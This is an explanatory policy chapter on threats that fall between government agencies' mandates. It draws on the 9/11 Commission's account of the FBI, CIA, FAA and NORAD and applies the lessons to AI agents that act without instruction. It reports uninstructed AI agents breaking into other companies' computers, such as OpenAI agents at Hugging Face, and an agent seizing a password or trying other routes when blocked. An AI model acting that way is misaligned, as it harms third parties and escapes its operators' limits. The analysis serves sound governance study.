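# Novel threats that fall between government agencies' mandates: from the September 11 hijackings to hostile action by AI systems

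## What it means for an agency to own a threat

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions on computers, with little or no human direction. Some agents have broken into other people's computers without any person telling them to. In July 2026, for example, agents run by the AI company OpenAI did this at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When this happens, someone in government has to decide which agency is responsible for dealing with it. Police forces pursue criminals, armies and intelligence services deal with hostile states, and regulators supervise companies, but a program that attacks without anyone's orders is not a criminal, a state or a company.

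New threats fell between agencies' jobs long before AI, because lawmakers and presidents design those jobs around the threats they already know. The best-documented case is September 11, 2001, when members of al Qaeda, a terrorist organization then based in Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners and flew three of them into buildings. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official report on the attacks, traced the disaster partly to the fact that no US agency had taken on the problem of a suicide hijacking planned abroad and carried out in the United States.

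### How governments draw mandates

An agency's mandate is the set of threats, places and powers that law or orders assign to it. The most familiar way to divide mandates is by actor: police and courts handle criminals, while diplomats, spies and soldiers handle foreign states. American policy on terrorism before 2001 closely followed this division. The government put individuals on trial and answered hostile governments with sanctions, reprisals or war. The 9/11 Commission wrote that Al Qaeda "fit neither category". The group's crimes approached the scale of war, but it had no territory or citizens that anyone could readily threaten.

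An agency's mandate depends as much on where a threat arises as on who poses it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) works abroad and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) mostly at home, a boundary the 9/11 Commission called the "foreign-domestic divide". Other mandates cover a sector, such as aviation or energy, so the same officials deal with both worn engine parts and bombs. Agencies also differ in what they may do once they find a problem. Some can open an investigation, others can fine a company or ground its planes, and only a few can use deadly force.

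Most real mandates mix these criteria, which works well enough when threats combine them in expected ways. An AI agent that attacks without being told to doesn't fit the expected combinations. The attacker is software, and it can run on a server in one country and damage a hospital in another. The firm that operates it and the hospital may also answer to different regulators.

### Gaps, overlaps and lead agencies

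A seam is a boundary between two agencies' mandates where each can reasonably think a matter belongs to the other, or to no one. In December 1998 George Tenet, who headed the CIA and nominally oversaw the other US intelligence agencies, issued a memorandum declaring war on al Qaeda and asking that no people or resources be spared. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, believed the memorandum applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that Tenet meant everyone else. Both readings were plausible, which makes seams hard to see from inside an agency. The 9/11 Commission found that the memorandum had little overall effect.

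Two problems can arise where agencies' mandates meet. One is a gap, where no agency is responsible for a threat. In the 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reacted to specific, credible threats against aircraft, but it did not try to work out how terrorists might exploit weaknesses in domestic aviation generally, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that "no one in the government was taking on that role". The other is an overlap, where several agencies are responsible and none leads. In January 2000 American officials were following two al Qaeda operatives through Southeast Asia but lost them in Bangkok, and the two men flew on to Los Angeles. When the Commission asked who had been managing the case, the CIA's head of operations replied that everyone involved was responsible.

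From outside, a gap and an overlap look the same because no agency acts in either case. A gap calls for a new duty, but adding a duty to an overlap makes it worse. An overlap needs a lead agency, one that the government has named in advance to direct the others on a given kind of incident. The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies of 2001 to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

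For cyberattacks, the US government has tried to name the responsible agencies in advance. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41, divided the response to a serious cyber incident into separate jobs. It put the FBI in charge of threat response, which means pursuing the attacker by collecting evidence, working out who or what carried out the attack (attribution), and disrupting further attacks. It gave the Department of Homeland Security asset response, which means helping the victim repair and protect its systems, and gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the job of pooling intelligence. These agencies are leads in a rather weak sense, because each coordinates only its own line of work, and every agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. Above them, the directive put committees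 of the National Security Council, which coordinate policy but do not run operations.

### A working test of ownership

An agency can have a threat somewhere in its mandate and still be unable to do much about it. The working test here is therefore stricter. An agency owns a threat if it is the one named body that has

- the duty to deal with the threat,
- the information to see it,
- the legal authority to act, and
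- the capacity to do so, meaning people, skills and equipment.

No statute or directive contains this test; it is this reference's own.

Suppose a dead oak leans over a town road. The highways department has a duty to keep the road clear, an inspector's report on the tree, and a crew with a chainsaw. But the oak stands in a private garden, and the crew may not enter without the owner's consent or a court order. The owner is abroad, and the court does not sit until Thursday. Everybody at the department knows what to do, but they have no authority to do it before then, and the tree could fall on a car while they wait.

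Officials met the same problem in a 1998 tabletop exercise, a rehearsal in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, described terrorists who seize a Learjet in Atlanta, load it with explosives and fly it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base, but to use them they would need rules of engagement from the President, and there was no mechanism for getting those rules. The 9/11 Commission found that the exercise ended without a clear resolution.

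The missing part can also be duty. In late 1999 NSA analysts picked up communications about the travelers whom officials would soon lose in Bangkok. The agency's database held enough information to identify one of them by his full name, Nawaf al Hazmi, who later became a hijacker. Nobody looked, because the NSA saw itself as a service for other agencies and "waited to be asked", in the words of the 9/11 Commission.

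The four parts also affect one another. The Commission noticed that agencies sometimes fit their mission to their means by "defining away the hardest part of their job", so an agency that lacks the capacity for a duty can come to believe that the duty belongs elsewhere.

The test is arguably too demanding. Democracies split these powers on purpose, partly so that the people who spy do not also make arrests, and PPD-41 splits them by design. An agency that fails the test is therefore not necessarily badly designed. But a split causes delay, because the agency with the duty must ask others for the part it lacks, and in a fast-moving attack the outcome may depend on how long that takes.

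### The agencies involved

Most of the American bodies that matter here existed in 2001, and all of them exist now.

| Body | What it does | When it matters most here |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates federal crimes, terrorism and foreign spying, chiefly inside the United States | 2001 and 2026 |
| CIA | Collects intelligence and runs covert operations abroad | 2001 |
| FAA | Regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control | 2001 |
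| North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) | US-Canadian military command that watches and defends the continent's airspace | 2001 |
| National Security Council | The President's forum, with its own staff, for coordinating agencies on security | 2001 and 2026 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Part of the Department of Homeland Security; helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks | 2026 |
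| NSA | Intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks | 2001 and 2026 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Small Commerce Department office that tests AI models and helps to write voluntary guidance | 2026 |
| Director of national intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies | 2026 |

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence would also head the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, together with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, and CAISI has become CAISSI in official documents. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) noted that the task force does not include CISA, the agency whose staff help the victims of break-ins.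 Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could stumble when it tries to work with infrastructure operators.

### Misuse, malfunction and hostile action

An AI system can do harm in several ways, and the differences decide which of these agencies has a claim to the case.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, and it is common. CISA said that by November 2026 it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, which are packages of AI agents that automate the stages of a cyberattack (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The victims included federal and state agencies. The agents may carry out most of such an attack, but a person launches them, so investigators can hope to trace the attack to a criminal or a foreign state.

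An AI system malfunctions when it fails at its job, as when a chatbot invents a court case or a model that controls a pump misreads a sensor. People may get hurt, but engineers and safety regulators have long experience with harm that comes from a task done badly.

An AI system takes hostile action when it acts harmfully against people or systems without a person having ordered it to, whatever its reasons. "Hostile" describes the action as the victim experiences it and does not imply that the system has malice or an inner life. For example, an AI agent might take a stranger's password simply because the password was useful for finishing a routine assignment. The line between hostile action and malfunction is blurry, since any unwanted behavior can be called a fault, but a capable agent, unlike a faulty sensor, may look for another way in when someone blocks the first.

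Official categories were slow to include hostile action by AI systems. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a government workshop in May, proposed two kinds of AI incident: attacks on AI systems, and "misuse or malfunction". They counted reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, as a malfunction, along with factual errors and flattery. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divided incidents into intentional and unintentional ones. It listed "unauthorized decisions" by an AI system as unintentional, along with data drift and user error. These schemes would put an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers in the same category as a chatbot that forgot what it was told.

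By October the government had its own term, "control incident." *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from NSA, CISA and CAISI's parent institute, NIST, defines it as an incident in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Under the guide, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A single event can be both, as when an uninstructed agent breaks into another company's network, or only a control incident, as when an agent makes unauthorized payments or moves machinery.

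This is close to hostile action, but NIST, NSA and CISA count a breach of the operator's limits even if no outsider suffers, while hostile action requires harm to somebody. They also treat an agent as instructed if an adversary has planted commands in the material it reads (prompt injection) or built a hidden trigger into the model. That seems the right place to draw the line, because when an adversary gave the orders, there is a person to pursue and the case is misuse.

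*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Here the term means, slightly more narrowly, that an AI system acts outside its operator's limits and the operator fails to stop or reverse the action. Hostile action can occur without loss of control, for example when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server and its operator switches it off within a minute.

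### Mandates written around human intent

These distinctions have practical consequences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors must show that a defendant gained access intentionally and knew the facts that made it unauthorized. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) writes that no one at OpenAI or any other leading AI company directed or even suggested the break-ins that their agents carried out. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the act as it stands. Yet a human who did the same things would plainly be committing a crime. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession attached if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

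Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, disagrees with Bailey. He argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, because after a few incidents everyone knows what the agents can do. But a company could know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that this agent was entering that computer without permission, and Kajunju conceded that applying the act could be complicated. Even if he is right about who is to blame afterwards, that still leaves open who should stop an agent while it is running.

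Some of the rules for responding to cyberattacks rest on the same assumption. In 2016 the White House defined a cyber incident by its effects on computers and information, without mentioning a culprit, so an AI agent's break-in qualifies. But it gave the FBI the lead on threat response because serious incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor" or some other link to national security. The secretary of homeland security at the time described the FBI's part more bluntly, in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, as investigating the crime "so that we can hunt down the bad actor". Asset response doesn't depend on there being a bad actor, since CISA's staff can help to repair a server whoever or whatever got in. Pursuing the attacker becomes awkward, however, when prosecutors doubt that anyone committed a crime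 and the attacker is a program on a company's own machines.

In the first hours of an incident, nobody may know what kind of case it is. On November 13, 2026, a telecommunications failure stopped all flights in the United States, and a reporter asked the secretary of homeland security whether AI might be involved. He replied that "you just cannot rule out anything at this point" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The government later said it had no evidence of a cyberattack, the Associated Press reported. The FAA could keep aircraft on the ground without knowing the cause, because its authority over aviation doesn't depend on the cause. But investigators whose mandate depends on the actor have to form some view of who or what the actor is before they can be sure the case is theirs.

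## How hijacking and terrorism were divided among agencies before September 2001

Before September 2001, the CIA, the FBI, the FAA and NORAD did most of the work of protecting Americans from hijackers, but nobody in the government had the job of preventing an attack like the one on September 11. Officials in several of these agencies had thought about a suicide hijacking. By late August 2001, the immigration service was holding one al Qaeda operative and the FBI was looking for two more.

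### What each agency guarded against

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it gave the agency no police powers and no security role at home, because the FBI had lobbied to keep internal security for itself and some people feared creating an American Gestapo. The 9/11 Commission describes CIA officers working from stations abroad and relying heavily on friendly foreign intelligence services. Even so, it found that the CIA was "plainly the lead agency" against al Qaeda and that the FBI played a very secondary part. The agency that knew most about al Qaeda therefore could not arrest or search anyone in the United States.

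The NSA was just as wary of anything domestic. It could not deliberately collect the communications of people in the United States without a warrant. It could have sought warrants for calls between the United States and suspected terrorist facilities in the Middle East, but its officials believed this was the FBI's role.

The FBI focused on criminal cases. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a companion chapter to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, describes 56 largely independent field offices that the Bureau judged by their arrests, indictments and convictions. An intelligence investigation could take years and produce none of these, so such work did little for an agent's career. In 2000, twice as many agents worked on drugs as on counterterrorism, and the FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the country.

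The FBI's skill at solving cases was part of the problem. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, agents traced a piece of a rental van and arrested the man who had rented it when he came back for his $400 deposit. The convictions that followed left the impression that the courts could cope with this kind of terrorism. But a trial settles whether the defendants are guilty, and doesn't require anyone to ask whether other terrorists are at large or what they might try next.

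The Bureau also had good reason to be cautious about watching people who had committed no crime. Congressional investigators in the 1970s had exposed illegal wiretaps and FBI spying on political figures, including Martin Luther King, and the Bureau had lost its Domestic Intelligence Division as a result.

The FAA had a duty to protect air travelers against terrorism, but its officials worried mainly about bombs. Nobody had hijacked an airliner inside the United States for ten years, and a bomb seemed deadlier and easier to get on board. A presidential commission under Vice President Al Gore took much the same view in 1997. FAA officials expected hijackers to want something, such as asylum or the release of prisoners. Their "Common Strategy", based on scores of hijackings since the 1960s, was for crews to go along with the demands, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the military.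 One official told the 9/11 Commission that suicide "wasn't in the game plan". Airport screeners let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches, and the FAA's 33 air marshals did not guard domestic flights.

NORAD's mandate could have covered an attack from inside the country. The United States and Canada set it up in 1958 to defend North American airspace, without distinguishing between internal and external threats. But the threat at the time was Soviet bombers, and the 9/11 Commission found that NORAD's commanders came to define the job as stopping attacks from outside. After the Cold War, the number of US bases with fighters on alert fell from 26 to seven, with two aircraft at each. Some Pentagon officials wanted to close those seven bases as well.

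President Clinton's directives on terrorism in 1995 and 1998 followed the same lines. They largely left the FBI and the Justice Department in charge at home, and the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in charge abroad. Richard Clarke was to coordinate the two halves from the White House as chair of the Counterterrorism Security Group, a committee of officials from the agencies concerned. But Attorney General Janet Reno had been uneasy about his powers, and the wording restricted him to advising on budgets and coordinating guidelines that the agencies agreed among themselves, so he could not give orders to the FBI or the CIA.

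### The idea of a suicide hijacking

The government had been receiving reports about aircraft as weapons for years. In 1995 a man arrested in the Philippines over a plot to bomb airliners told police there that he and an accomplice had discussed crashing a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 an intelligence agency told the FBI's New York office about an alleged plan to fly an aircraft full of explosives from Libya into the World Trade Center. The New York office asked for more information about the source, but the FBI never tried to put such reports together, according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

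The FAA's intelligence office came closest to describing what later happened. In August 1999 its analysts wrote a paper on the danger of a hijacking by al Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main scenarios. They judged it unlikely because they assumed that bin Laden would want to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, an extremist cleric in an American prison, and a suicide hijacking would leave no chance to do so. They therefore called it "an option of last resort".

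This reasoning assumed that al Qaeda had the same aims as the hijackers in the Common Strategy, who always had demands. CIA analysts knew more about al Qaeda's aims and might have corrected this assumption, but the 9/11 Commission found that the CIA wrote no assessments of hijacking scenarios. The FAA's analysts also had little influence within their own agency. Its administrator did not routinely read the daily intelligence and was unaware of much of what her intelligence unit knew about hijacking threats. Before the attacks, the FAA gave airlines and airports a CD-ROM presentation that mentioned suicide hijackings, but added that "fortunately" there was no sign of any group thinking along those lines. It ordered no new security measures.

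NORAD also held exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons, usually to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One proposed scenario had a hijacked airliner crash into the Pentagon. Planners dropped it early because it seemed too unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

Even that scenario had the airliner coming from overseas. That assumption made defense easier, because the military has time to identify an aircraft crossing an ocean and send up fighters, but may have only minutes if the aircraft takes off from an American airport. The 9/11 Commission accepted that NORAD would have struggled to get money for defenses against something that had never happened, but noted that NORAD's leaders had not gathered the available intelligence and tried to make the case.

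Clarke had worried about aircraft since at least the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. When the Defense Department declined to contribute to an air defense plan for the games, he tried to put one together with the Treasury Department's resources. The Learjet exercise of 1998 showed that the problem remained, and in early 2000 he devoted most of a meeting of his group to a possible al Qaeda hijacking. Officials in Washington thus continued to discuss the threat in committee, but the 9/11 Commission concluded that Clarke "did not, or could not" press the agencies to fix the weaknesses in aviation security. He later testified that a specific warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threats, probably many more.

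After Pearl Harbor, the intelligence agencies learned a method for sorting speculative theories about surprise attacks. They would think through how an enemy might launch one, identify the telltale signs, collect intelligence on those signs, and put defenses in place against the worst possibilities. By 2001 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was responsible for warning about terrorist attacks, but it never applied this method to hijacked aircraft. The 9/11 Commission believed that if it had, analysts would soon have noticed that the plotters' main difficulty was finding someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet. The obvious sign to watch for would then have been a suspected terrorist at a flight school. This reasoning takes only a few steps, though it is easier to see in hindsight. FBI agents in two cities reported such signs in July and August 2001.

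### The warnings of 2001

Threat reports rose sharply in the spring of 2001, and most of them concerned attacks abroad. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes them almost week by week. On April 13 the FBI asked all its field offices for information about Sunni extremists but did not suggest a threat inside the United States. In mid-May an anonymous caller told an American embassy that bin Laden's supporters were planning an attack in the United States with high explosives. Clarke's group put the tip first on its May 17 agenda, but nobody could confirm it. Later that month, after reports of a possible hostage plot, the FAA told airlines about a potential hijacking to free prisoners.

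By June the reports were much more alarming. On June 12 the CIA passed on information that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was later found to have planned the September attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States and meet colleagues already there. On June 22 the CIA warned its station chiefs of a possible suicide attack on an American target within days. Officials quickly closed the embassy in Yemen, moved warships out of port in Bahrain and raised the alert for troops in six countries to the highest level. On June 28 Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security advisor, that a major attack was likely in July.

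In a message on July 2, the FBI told federal agencies and local police that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack in the United States but could not rule one out. It asked them to be vigilant and report suspicious activity, but suggested no specific steps to prevent an attack.

On July 5 Clarke met officials from the immigration service, the FAA, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the Customs Service, the CIA and the FBI, so that the CIA could brief the domestic agencies. The briefing concentrated on threats overseas. No one asked the agencies how they planned to respond or told them what to do. Officials who attended said they were told not to pass the information on, which they took to mean that they could brief their superiors but could not send advisories to their staff around the country. A National Security Council official remembered it differently, saying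 they were supposed to take the information back to their agencies and "do what you can" with it, within the limits of secrecy. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary that she could share with her field offices, but never got one.

The officials who might have given clearer orders also thought mostly of targets abroad. The CIA briefed Attorney General John Ashcroft on the same day, but only about threats outside the United States. On July 19 the acting director of the FBI, Thomas Pickard, told the heads of his field offices to have their evidence response teams, which gather evidence after an attack, ready to move at a moment's notice. He did not ask the offices to find out whether anyone was planning an attack.

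On August 6 President Bush received a briefing article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al Qaeda in his daily briefs that year, and the first about an attack at home. The article mentioned suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings" and about 70 FBI investigations. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he found the number of investigations heartening, but the CIA had repeated the FBI's figure and nobody had checked what it was based on. Neither Clarke's group nor any other part of the National Security Council met to discuss the article, and the Commission found no sign that the President and his top advisers discussed an attack in the United States again before September 11.

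The 9/11 Commission concluded that the plot fell into a "void between the foreign and domestic threats". Intelligence officers abroad watched for attacks on Americans there, while domestic agencies expected any danger to come from sleeper cells, terrorists already settled in the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the United States to attack targets inside it, as the hijackers did.

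Within the White House, it was also unclear who was responsible for joining the two sides. Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, did not think it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies, and regarded Clarke's group as the link between the two sides. Roger Cressey, who worked for Clarke, said that the group did not tell agencies how to respond, and that those working overseas did not need to be told because they had a "playbook" for such threats. But in an email to Rice four days after the attacks, Clarke wrote that the domestic agencies, including the FAA, had known that his group expected a major attack and that it could come in the United States. Both accounts can be true, because an agency can know that an attack is coming without knowing that it is supposed to act.

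Few of these warnings gave a time, place or method, and the 9/11 Commission could not say for certain that any of them concerned the September 11 plot. But the FBI had three more specific leads that summer.

### The Phoenix memo

On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo suggesting that bin Laden might be sending students to American civil aviation schools. He had noticed an "inordinate number" of people of interest to the FBI taking aviation courses in Arizona. He recommended that headquarters list the schools, contact them, ask the intelligence agencies what they knew, and look into getting visa information on the students.

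Williams suspected that the students would find jobs in the aviation industry and learn how to make an aircraft crash or where to hide a bomb on one. He was not thinking of suicide pilots. He had no evidence of a particular plot, so he marked the memo "routine" and expected to wait at least a couple of months for an answer.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General traced the memo's path through the FBI. The Phoenix office did not load it into the FBI's computer system until July 27. Three days later an assistant at headquarters passed it to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, because of the type of case number Williams had used. That analyst thought it belonged to the unit that dealt with bin Laden, where another analyst agreed to take it but wanted to do some research first. On August 7 the first analyst closed the assignment in the computer, with a note that the two units would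 "reconvene on this issue".

The bin Laden analyst mentioned the memo to her supervisor, who accepted her plan without reading the memo. She sent a copy to a colleague in another field office for comment, but the colleague saw nothing that affected her own work and did not reply. More urgent threats then took up the analyst's time until September 11. The FBI had a separate division for the kind of broad research Williams wanted, but that division's only bin Laden specialist had moved to another unit in early July, and nobody had replaced her.

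Williams had also sent the memo to New York, where the FBI kept most of its expertise on al Qaeda. An agent on the bin Laden squad read it in August and thought the theory was wrong. He saw that the recommendations were for headquarters and didn't tell Williams what he thought. None of the supervisors named on the memo saw it, because the computer system notified only the person assigned the work. Nobody sent the memo to the FAA.

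The inspector general found that everyone who handled the memo had followed FBI policy. That finding is more worrying than misconduct would have been, because careful employees could repeat the failure. But the memo would not have exposed the plot by itself. The 9/11 Commission thought a prompt response to it might have led the FBI to take its next lead more seriously.

### The wall

Investigators following the other two leads ran into a legal barrier known as "the wall", which separated the FBI's intelligence work from its criminal work. It started with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. For an ordinary search warrant, investigators must show probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime. FISA set up a special court that could approve surveillance, and eventually searches, if investigators showed probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.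 A terrorist group could count as a foreign power. Judges interpreted the act as requiring FISA searches to be primarily for intelligence, so that prosecutors couldn't use them to get around the stricter criminal rules.

Justice Department lawyers therefore worried that a court might throw out a case if prosecutors had steered an intelligence investigation. In July 1995 Attorney General Reno issued procedures that both regulated and required information sharing between the FBI and prosecutors. The department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took warrant requests to the FISA court, then made itself the only channel for that information, though Reno's procedures did not give it that role.

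FBI agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could share nothing from FISA searches with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that they could share no intelligence with them at all. A deputy director of the FBI had warned agents that too much sharing could end a career, and the NSA began to mark its reports on bin Laden as requiring permission before anyone could show them to criminal investigators. The 9/11 Commission showed that the restrictions agents followed in 2001 were much stricter than the actual rules.

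### Zacarias Moussaoui

On August 15, 2001, a manager at a flight school near Minneapolis called the local FBI about a student, Zacarias Moussaoui. Moussaoui had no pilot's license, had paid more than $8,000 in cash, and said he wanted only to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The FBI agent who got the case was a pilot. Within half an hour, his office had opened an intelligence investigation rather than a criminal one, because the call had not provided evidence of a crime.

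That same day, an immigration agent checked official records and found that Moussaoui, a French citizen, had stayed in the country longer than he was allowed. An FBI supervisor at headquarters suggested following him to see whom he met, but the Minneapolis agents wanted to stop his training at once. Immigration officers arrested him on the evening of August 16. He had $32,000 in the bank that he could not explain and a laptop that he refused to let them search. The agent concluded that Moussaoui was planning to use an aircraft for terrorism.

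From then on, most of the effort went into getting permission to search the laptop. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) describes how the agent's acting supervisor called a federal prosecutor on the evening of the arrest. The supervisor outlined the case only as a hypothetical, because he was not sure how much he could share from an intelligence investigation. The prosecutor said it sounded close to enough for a criminal warrant, and later told the inspector general that he would have sought one that night if the FBI had asked. A senior prosecutor left the agent a message the next day. When he called her back on August 20, he said he could not discuss the case without approval from FBI headquarters and the Justice Department.

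The agent asked headquarters for that approval. Officials there did not think there was enough evidence for a criminal warrant, and the Minneapolis agents feared prosecutors would say the same, so they sought a FISA warrant instead, which required them to connect Moussaoui to a foreign power. French officials linked him to Ibn al Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya. Headquarters decided this link was not enough, and its lawyers declined to submit an application.

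Headquarters had given the Moussaoui case to the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, whose analyst had closed the Phoenix assignment on August 7. The unit's chief was the first person named on Williams's memo, but he had not seen the memo when he took in the case less than two weeks after the analyst closed the assignment. Williams had also mentioned Khattab, because one of the students in Arizona had pictures of him and bin Laden on his walls. No official had both files, and it is hard to know what one who did would have decided.

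People outside the FBI also knew about Moussaoui. On August 23 CIA officials briefed their director, George Tenet, under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that he saw it as an FBI case and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The next day the CIA sent a cable to its offices in London and Paris that described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker". On September 4 FBI headquarters sent a summary to the FAA and five other agencies, but left out the agent's view that Moussaoui had planned to hijack a plane. The agent went to the local FAA office to give it the missing details, but the FAA appears to have done nothing in response.

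By then the FBI had decided to deport Moussaoui to France and ask the police there to search his belongings. It was still arranging this on September 11, and it obtained a criminal warrant that day, after the attacks.

Coleen Rowley, the lawyer in the Minneapolis office, later accused headquarters of deliberately obstructing the agents. The inspector general spread the blame more widely, citing both poor work by individuals and what JURIST's *FBI botched pre-9/11 Moussaoui investigation at all levels* (2006) quotes as "more substantial systemic deficiencies". The missing evidence did exist. Two days after the attacks, the British government received intelligence that Moussaoui had been at an al Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already helping American investigators, also recognized him from the camps, and had been available for questioning throughout the dispute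 over the warrant. The 9/11 Commission believed that either piece of information would have settled the dispute.

### Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi

The third lead concerned the two al Qaeda men whom officials had lost in Bangkok in January 2000. The CIA knew at the time that Khalid al Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March 2000 it received a cable reporting that Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not tell the FBI about the visa or the flight, and it did not put the men on the State Department's terrorist watchlist. Officers in the CIA's bin Laden unit did not follow a case from beginning to end as an FBI agent would. By the time the cable came in, the officer who had dealt with the January trip had moved on to other work. Several people opened the cable, but none acted on it.

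In January 2001 an informant who worked with both the FBI and the CIA looked at surveillance photographs from a meeting that Mihdhar had attended in Malaysia. He recognized another man there as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* three months earlier. This gave much more reason to suspect Mihdhar. But the informant spoke almost no English, and a CIA officer usually talked to him without translating for the FBI agent present. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI could not see.

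On June 11 an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst took some of the photographs to New York and showed them to agents on the *Cole* case. The agents wanted to know why anyone had been following these men. The FBI analyst had found NSA reports about the meeting, but she didn't mention them because they carried the warning against sharing with criminal investigators. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. He later explained that he said nothing because he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed that he would have spoken up if he had known anything. Two days later Mihdhar got a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

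Another FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, connected the information in the old cables in late August while going through them in her spare time. The immigration service told her and the analyst from the New York meeting that Mihdhar was probably in the country. On August 24 both men went onto the State Department's watchlist. Officials could use that list to stop people at embassies and borders, but the FAA kept its own no-fly list, which had just 12 names. The FAA's longtime head of aviation security did not know the State Department's list existed until a 9/11 Commission hearing in 2004.

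On August 28, the analyst who had been in New York asked the office there to find Mihdhar. She marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the *Cole* agents read it and wanted to join the search, but she told him that only intelligence agents could take part. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die" because of the wall.

She had misunderstood the rules. The 9/11 Commission found that the agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the open *Cole* investigation, and that the NSA had approved sharing its information with the agent. Because of this mistake, the FBI shut out the agents who knew most about al Qaeda and about finding suspects. The search went instead to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had listed on his entry form, and on September 11 he asked the Los Angeles office for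 help.

Both men had used their real names in the United States. The 9/11 Commission thought that a larger search might have found them, though investigators would have needed luck. It thought agents could then have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that detaining them might have derailed the plot. The Commission rejected the view of many FBI witnesses that agents could only have followed the men onto the planes.

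### Who owned the threat on September 10, 2001

The table applies the four-part test of ownership to a suicide hijacking that foreigners planned abroad and carried out at home.

| Body | Duty | Information | Authority | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Against al Qaeda abroad | The most of any agency, including Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | None to arrest or search at home | Strong abroad, but no analysis of aircraft as weapons |
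| FBI | Against terrorism at home | All three leads, in different hands | Arrests, and searches with a warrant | Few analysts, and one agent looking for Mihdhar |
| FAA | To protect air travelers from terrorism | Little about terrorists inside the country | Could order new security measures | 40 people in its intelligence unit, with little influence |
| NORAD | To defend the airspace, which it read as stopping attacks from outside | None about hijackings inside the country | Needed the President or the secretary of defense to approve shooting down an airliner | 14 fighters on alert in the United States |
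| Clarke's group | To coordinate the agencies | Wide, but without the agencies' internal reports | None over the agencies | No investigators or forces of its own |

No agency passed the test, though the FBI came closest. It alone was responsible for gathering intelligence on terrorism inside the country, and it had people who could make arrests. Its weakness was information. The FBI held all three leads, but they didn't reach the employees who needed them. *Counterterrorism Evolves* says the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". Pickard, its acting director, heard about Moussaoui's arrest and the search for Mihdhar only on September 11.

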